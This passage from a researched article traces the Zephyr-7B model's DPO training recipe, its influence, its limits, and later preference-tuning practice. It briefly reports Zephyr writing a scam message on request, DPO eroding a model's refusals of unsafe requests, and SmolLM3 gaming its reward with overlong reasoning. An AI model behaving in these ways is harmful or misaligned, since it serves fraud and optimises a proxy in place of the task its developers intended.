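Stability AI then used the approach for a smaller model, *StableLM 2 Zephyr 1.6B*, again crediting Zephyr's pipeline and naming DPO as the method. Between them, Stability AI and the Allen Institute had applied versions of the recipe to models ranging from 1.6 billion to 70 billion parameters.

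Hugging Face used the name Zephyr for a series of models, not all of which followed Zephyr-7B's recipe. The model released in October 2023 was the second version, labelled beta; the first, alpha, had scored 6.88 on MT-Bench. A later Zephyr with 141 billion parameters used ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) instead of DPO. ORPO also learns from preference pairs but, as Lambert explained in his Stanford talk, needs no reference model.

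The original model was still widely downloaded more than two years after its release. A copy of Hugging Face's *zephyr 7b beta* download page stored in June 2026 shows 157,594 downloads in the previous month. This figure does not measure how many models other people trained from Zephyr.

### DPO models with no stated debt

Other companies adopted DPO within about two months of Zephyr's release. Latent Space names Intel's Neural Chat and a Mistral model as examples, and Lambert said in the interview that DPO releases were "becoming expected". The timing is weak evidence that Zephyr persuaded them, because the DPO paper had been public since May and a company with its own research staff could have worked from that.

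Intel had its own preference data, the orca_dpo_pairs set that appears in Stability AI's draft. Zephyr's influence on Mistral is harder to judge. Mistral had made Zephyr's base model, so its staff had good reason to notice how DPO had improved it. Mistral also used DPO to train Mixtral Instruct, a larger chat model, but there is no stated link between that model and Zephyr.

Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and teacher, explained DPO's rise through the original paper and a big company's model, without mentioning Zephyr. In *Outstanding Research Without Massive Compute*, a letter to readers written a few weeks after the NeurIPS conference of December 2023, he praised the Stanford authors for replacing a complicated algorithm with a simple one. He cited Mixtral as a top-performing model that used DPO.

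Meta released Llama 3, which also used DPO, in April 2024 without describing the preference tuning in detail. Lambert expected a paper to follow but thought Meta very unlikely to publish its human preference data. Zephyr, by contrast, relied entirely on AI feedback. Meta had already done preference tuning at scale for Llama 2, so it did not need Zephyr to show that the general approach was worthwhile.

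### Contemporaries that chose reinforcement learning

Some of the best open chat models of the time used reinforcement learning instead of DPO. Xwin-LM came out in September 2023, before Zephyr, and its developers described it as trained with RLHF. According to Lambert, its 70B version was the first model to beat GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. Tunstall and colleagues report scores of 95.57 for Xwin-LM 70B, 95.28 for GPT-4 and 90.60 for Zephyr.

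Xwin-LM had good scores but much less influence on how others trained their models, because developers had no recipe to repeat. Lambert noted in his slides that it came with "no details, no paper", and Interconnects reported complaints about this.

Soon after Zephyr, a Berkeley group released Starling, another 7B model. The group built a new preference dataset, Nectar, and trained a reward model on rankings of several answers instead of pairs. They then fine-tuned Starling with a method similar to PPO. Starling scored 8.09 on MT-Bench, compared with Zephyr's 7.34, and Lambert says only GPT-4 scored higher at the time. Nvidia's SteerLM project, which worked with ratings of qualities such as helpfulness, reported better results from PPO than from DPO.

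Starling's data and reward model were also new, so its lead over Zephyr doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm. Still, that lead makes it hard to argue that DPO spread because it produced the best models. Lambert said in the Latent Space interview that DPO spread because it was far simpler to implement, and because academics and open-source developers care more about being able to improve on each other's work than about reaching the highest score. He expected most new models to use DPO for the next six months, even though it was still unclear which method was better.

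### What participants say about Zephyr's influence

In his *Life after DPO* slides, Lambert summarises Zephyr as "DPO works" and Tülu 2 as "DPO scales", and calls Zephyr the "first model to make a splash with DPO". He also credits the Zephyr project with discovering the low learning rates that had become standard by May 2024. This claim is easier to test than the one about making a splash, and Tülu 2's use of settings copied from Zephyr supports it.

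In the Latent Space interview he also calls Zephyr "a kind of step change in people's perception" of open models, and says several products incorporated it within weeks. You.com, a search company, was experimenting with it, and one newsletter writer used it in place of ChatGPT for feedback on drafts. These are anecdotes, but they describe actual use rather than scores from GPT-4.

Lambert is not a neutral source. He credits Zephyr with making DPO work and Tülu 2 with making it scale, and he co-wrote the Zephyr paper and worked on Tülu 2. However, he had left Hugging Face by the time Zephyr came out, and he says the Tülu 2 project was already under way when he joined it. He also gives prominent space to Starling and SteerLM, whose results favoured PPO.

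In *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), Hugging Face writes that it trained Zephyr to show that DPO "works at scale". The 2023 paper states a different aim, which was to use DPO to produce a small chat model that responds well to users' requests. Seven billion parameters was not large even then, and Lambert's slides credit Tülu 2 with scaling DPO. The playbook's statement, written two years later, may describe what Zephyr came to represent better than what its makers intended.

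## Limits of the recipe and what came after it

### GPT-4 as rater and judge

Zephyr learned to prefer answers that GPT-4 had rated higher, and GPT-4 then judged Zephyr's own answers on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. High scores could therefore mean that the model had learned GPT-4's preferences, which people may not share. Tunstall and colleagues call this reliance on GPT-4, which has known biases, the main limitation of their study. In Interconnects, Lambert suggested that using GPT-4-rated data could count as a hard-to-measure form of test contamination.

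GPT-4 favours long answers, so when two models have equal win rates, many people consider the one with shorter answers stronger. By that standard, Tülu 2 7B did better than Zephyr, because it nearly matched Zephyr on AlpacaEval with much shorter answers.

Some people also labelled Zephyr overfitted in their evaluation tables. Lambert called this premature, though he understood the suspicion, because more DPO on UltraFeedback does keep raising AlpacaEval scores. He replied that the MT-Bench differences between the Zephyr team's shorter and longer runs were probably noise. That is a fair answer to the claim that extra epochs damaged the model, but it leaves open whether the AlpacaEval gains were worth having, as Lambert admitted about Tülu 2.

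Tests with fixed answers give a check that does not depend on GPT-4's taste. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained Tülu 2's 13B SFT model on UltraFeedback with DPO and ran 11 benchmarks. Instruction following, which includes AlpacaEval, rose by 8.6 points. Reasoning rose by 3.1 and coding by 0.8, while factual knowledge did not improve. So DPO on this data did more than please GPT-4, but the gains were much smaller where GPT-4 was not the judge. (Truthfulness rose by 12.7 points, and a preference dataset built from Stack Exchange votes raised it by nearly as much.)

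In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), including three co-authors of the DPO paper, doubted that preference tuning was responsible for even the real gains. They noted that popular recipes used GPT-3.5 for SFT answers and the stronger GPT-4 for preferences. Zephyr's recipe fits this description, and they name UltraChat among the datasets GPT-3.5 generated. Preference tuning might then be making up for a weak teacher in the first stage.

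To test this, they trained several base models on the same ShareGPT prompts, either with SFT alone or with SFT followed by DPO. The two-stage version used 10% of the prompts for SFT and the rest for DPO, where GPT-4 chose between an answer from the SFT model and one from the teacher that had supplied its training answers. When GPT-3.5 was the teacher, DPO typically added more than 10 points to the AlpacaEval win rate. But SFT alone on GPT-4's answers matched or beat the two-stage version for every base model, and when GPT-4 was the teacher in both versions, DPO added little or nothing. These results are striking because GPT-4 also judged the test, which should have helped the models trained on its preferences.

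The Zephyr paper has no run that rules out a weak SFT teacher as the reason for DPO's gains. The team did try SFT on UltraFeedback's top-rated answers, which lowered the scores, but those answers came from 17 models of very mixed quality. Geng and colleagues later provided better evidence for DPO by improving a model with pairs of answers that were all weaker than its own. A weak SFT teacher therefore can't explain every gain from DPO, but it may well explain much of Zephyr's.

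Sharma and colleagues also swapped preference data between base models. Mistral 7B reached a win rate of 71.1% with pairs built from its own answers and 68.5% with pairs built from Llama 7B's. Llama 7B stayed below 48% with either set. The base model affected the win rate far more than the source of the answers did, which is another reason to attribute a good part of Zephyr's quality to Mistral 7B.

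### Safety

Zephyr's developers left safety to future work, and the model was the clear outlier on ToxiGen in the Tülu 2 team's comparison. The Zephyr paper's own samples also show unsafe behavior. Both the SFT and DPO models wrote a scam text message when asked, though the DPO model added a note that the message was for educational purposes. Tunstall and colleagues thought that adding examples of harmful requests to the DPO stage would probably help.

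UltraFeedback seems to have little effect on safety. In experiments by Ivison and colleagues, DPO on UltraFeedback moved the 13B model's safety average from 91.8 to 91.9. DPO on a dataset of votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where volunteers compare chat models, cut the average to 58.1. The small change from UltraFeedback supports the view that Zephyr's problem came from its SFT data.

DPO can make a model safer if the preference pairs are about safety. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) started with a Llama 2 7B model that gave safe answers 41.6% of the time and trained it on pairs that ranked safety above helpfulness. DPO raised that rate to 55.4%, or to 71.8% if they first fine-tuned the model on the dataset's safe answers. Repeated rounds of DPO on the model's own new answers raised it to 99.9%.

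Lambert argued in Interconnects that any ToxiGen score is acceptable for downloadable weights, as long as chat services add suitable filters. That is reasonable for research models, but it makes each company that puts the weights into a product responsible for safety.

### What the loss leaves open

Because the DPO loss depends only on the margin between the chosen and rejected answers, training can lower it while making both answers less likely. With $\beta=0.1$, if the log-probability of the chosen answer falls by 10 nats and that of the rejected answer falls by 20, the margin is 1.0, the same as if the chosen answer had risen by 2 and the rejected one had fallen by 8. In the first case, the model has become about 22,000 times less likely to give the chosen answer.

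This happens in ordinary runs. Hugging Face's QLoRA version of the Zephyr recipe finished with average implicit rewards of −0.86 for chosen answers and −1.53 for rejected ones on held-out pairs. Training is meant to widen the margin between the two, which reached 0.66, and the model ranked 74% of the pairs correctly. But a negative reward means an answer has become less likely than under the reference model. The logged probabilities imply that this run used $\beta=0.01$, so the log-probability of chosen answers fell by about 86 nats on average and that of rejected ones by about 153.

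Those numbers look worse than they are because they cover whole answers. Over an answer of 300 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), a drop of 86 nats makes each token about 25% less likely on average. But probabilities must add up to one, so other answers have become more likely, and measuring only the chosen and rejected answers doesn't identify which ones.

Xu and colleagues give a minimal example of how DPO can fail. A reference model gives answers A and B with probability 0.5 each and never gives C. The only training pair prefers A to B. The DPO loss depends only on how likely A is relative to B, so a model that never gives B reaches the lowest possible loss even if it gives A with probability 0.1 and C with probability 0.9. PPO can't produce this model, because its penalty for departing from the reference model applies to every answer the model writes and rules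 out C. The example is extreme, since real models give no answer a probability of exactly zero. But in a simulation with eight possible answers, DPO raised one answer's probability from 0.11 to 0.23 even though that answer was missing from the data.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the chosen answer's probability. They consider it benign if the probability moves to answers that are just as good and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. To study it in the simplest setting, they trained models with DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

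The cause lies in how a language model picks its next token. It computes a vector $h$ from the text so far and scores each token $z$ by the inner product of $h$ with that token's own vector $W_z$. For one-token answers, the quantity that DPO increases is

$$\log\pi(y_c\mid x)-\log\pi(y_r\mid x)=\langle h,\ W_{y_c}-W_{y_r}\rangle$$

An update to $h$ therefore moves it along $W_{y_c}-W_{y_r}$. As a toy example, suppose the vectors have one coordinate, which measures agreement, with "Yes" at 1.5, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. If "No" is the chosen answer and "Never" the rejected one, the difference is +1, so the update moves $h$ towards agreement. Moving $h$ by one unit lowers the score of "Never" by 2 and that of "No" by 1, and raises that of "Yes" by 1.5. This increases the margin of "No" over "Never", which reduces the loss, but it also makes the model more likely to answer "Yes".

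The same thing can happen with full answers when the chosen and rejected ones are too alike. Razin and colleagues add up the vectors $h$ at every position of each answer, giving $H_c$ and $H_r$, and measure similarity by

$$\langle H_c, H_r\rangle-\|H_c\|^2$$

Pairs with a high score contributed most to the displacement, including in UltraFeedback. When the researchers used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the high-scoring pairs prevented this, and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss to keep the probability of the chosen answers from falling.

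Zephyr's displacement was probably mostly benign, since its chat scores rose. The two responses in each of its preference pairs also came from different models, so they should be less alike than two responses from the same model. Displacement matters more for people who reuse the recipe with narrower data, especially for safety training.

### Fixed answers and fresh ones

Zephyr was trained offline, whereas PPO works online and can correct the model's own mistakes. In late 2023, Lambert reported in Interconnects that many experts expected the lack of a separate reward model to hurt DPO, and that he had not heard of any commercial model trained with DPO. Two studies in 2024 compared DPO and PPO directly.

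Xu and colleagues found that PPO outperformed DPO on dialogue, and by a wide margin on code. On a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, GPT-4 rated the PPO model's answer better 42% of the time and the DPO model's better 30% of the time, and the rest were ties. A separate reward model gave the PPO answers an average score of 0.718 and the DPO answers 0.611. On CodeContests, a set of programming competition problems, a 34B model solved 22.4% of the problems after PPO and 0.0% after DPO.

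The CodeContests result is weak evidence about the usual gap between DPO and PPO. The SFT model had solved 15.2% of the problems, so DPO destroyed an existing skill, leaving a model that wrote meaningless fragments of code. PPO could fail badly too. On the introductory problems of APPS, another coding benchmark, a basic version of PPO cut the success rate from 38.6% to 18.0%. The rate reached 44.4% only after the team normalised the reward signal, used much larger batches and let the reference model slowly follow the chat model. This sensitivity to training settings helps explain why so few open developers got PPO to work in 2023.

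Ivison and colleagues found a much smaller gap. They trained the Tülu 2 13B model with both methods on five preference datasets, using the same data for DPO as for PPO's reward model. PPO had the higher average score on all five datasets, but its overall lead was only 0.7 points. On UltraFeedback the scores were 62.2 for PPO and 61.0 for DPO.

PPO's largest advantage over DPO was 2.9 points in coding, and it led by 1.3 points in reasoning. It also led by 2.3 points in safety, but that lead came entirely from the Chatbot Arena data, where DPO did particularly badly. PPO was 2.5 points behind in truthfulness.

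The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of algorithm. Across 14 preference datasets, the DPO models' average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, with UltraFeedback giving the highest. Switching from UltraFeedback's overall scores to its mean ratings, as Argilla had done, added 0.7 points, as much as the average gain from using PPO instead of DPO. A developer without the staff to run PPO therefore lost little by using DPO with good data.

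PPO differs from DPO in both its loss and its use of fresh answers, so these comparisons can't show which of the two matters. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, separated them by using the DPO loss on both old and new answers. They also tested GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a reinforcement learning method that writes several answers to each prompt and rewards each one relative to the group's average. These are their results on three sets of maths problems, as Hugging Face reproduces them in *The Smol Training Playbook*:

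| Training of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| DPO, answering model updated every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| DPO, answering model updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Offline DPO gained 6.3 points on Math500, compared with 11.3 for online DPO and 10.7 for GRPO. The DPO loss did as well as reinforcement learning when it used fresh answers, so stale data was the main handicap on these problems. The answers were fresh enough even when the model that wrote them was updated only every 100 steps.

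Xu and colleagues' experiments with repeated rounds of DPO only partly fit this. New answers closed much of the gap on dialogue, where the reward model's score rose from 0.611 to 0.678, but on code, repeated DPO still did worse than SFT. Their model often failed to write any correct program, and in those cases they used a solution from the dataset as the chosen answer. That may have brought back the original problem of learning from answers the model didn't write.

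Online DPO also loses some of the appeal of Zephyr's recipe, because the developer again has to generate answers during training and judge them with either a reward model or a program that checks the result.

### Hugging Face's later advice

*The Smol Training Playbook*, published in October 2025, describes how Hugging Face trained SmolLM3, a 3B model that can answer directly or reason at length first. It shows which parts of the Zephyr recipe the company kept.

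Low learning rates remained useful for preference tuning after Zephyr. The SmolLM3 team tried rates from 1e-7 to 1e-5, after SFT at 2e-5, and chose 1e-6 for its main runs. The playbook credits Zephyr with the rule that the best rate is about 10 times lower than for SFT, although Zephyr's own rate was 40 times lower. In practice, it recommends trying rates 5 to 20 times lower.

Zephyr's $\beta$ of 0.1 also gave SmolLM3 the best results, out of values from 0.01 to 0.99. But Hugging Face's playbook reverses the usual meaning of $\beta$, saying that a low value keeps the model close to the reference model. Lambert teaches that a high value does, which agrees with $\beta$'s role as the weight on the KL penalty. Lower values made SmolLM3 worse than its SFT version. Because of its mistake, Hugging Face takes this as a reason to follow the preference data more closely, but under the standard definition,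 it suggests that the model had drifted too far from the reference model.

The team did change the loss, choosing APO-zero, a form of Anchored Preference Optimization, over several alternatives because it had the best overall results on tests outside the training task. APO-zero addresses the weakness in DPO's margin by using separate terms to push the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down. On IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys explicit instructions, the APO-zero model scored 15 to 20 percentage points higher than the SFT model.

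Hugging Face still regards preference tuning as a good compromise between simplicity and performance, but warns that "static datasets run out of signal". The team skipped reinforcement learning for SmolLM3's release, mostly for lack of time. When it later applied GRPO to the direct-answer mode, the model's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, was nearly double its score with APO. In the first attempt, the model had raised its reward by writing very long chains of reasoning, so the team had to add a penalty for length.

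### DPO in 2025 and 2026

Several well-known open models still used DPO in late 2025, usually as one stage among several. Lambert lists these in his 2026 lecture:

- The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 used it on reasoning traces after SFT.
- Nvidia's Nemotron 3 combined it with a method that learns from single answers marked good or bad. A reward model had scored the data.
- Liquid AI's LFM2 used length-normalised DPO on partly refreshed answers, followed by reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards.

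Olmo 3 is closest to Zephyr's sequence of SFT followed by offline DPO. LFM2 differs more, with changes that address both the length bias and the fixed data.

Developers now use reinforcement learning for much of the training in maths, coding and other skills where a program can check the answer. If they have a stronger model available, they can also use on-policy distillation, in which the small model writes an answer and the stronger one grades it token by token. Hugging Face cites results from Alibaba's Qwen3 project, where a small model initially scored 55.0 on the AIME 2024 competition. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 67.6 using 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4 using 1,800. With distillation, however, the stronger model's ability limits what the small model can learn.

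As of 2026, Lambert thinks DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one. He thinks it works especially well when training data comes from many different teachers, and that it may add less to cleaner recipes. In his view, most large labs have enough engineers to use methods that can produce better models.
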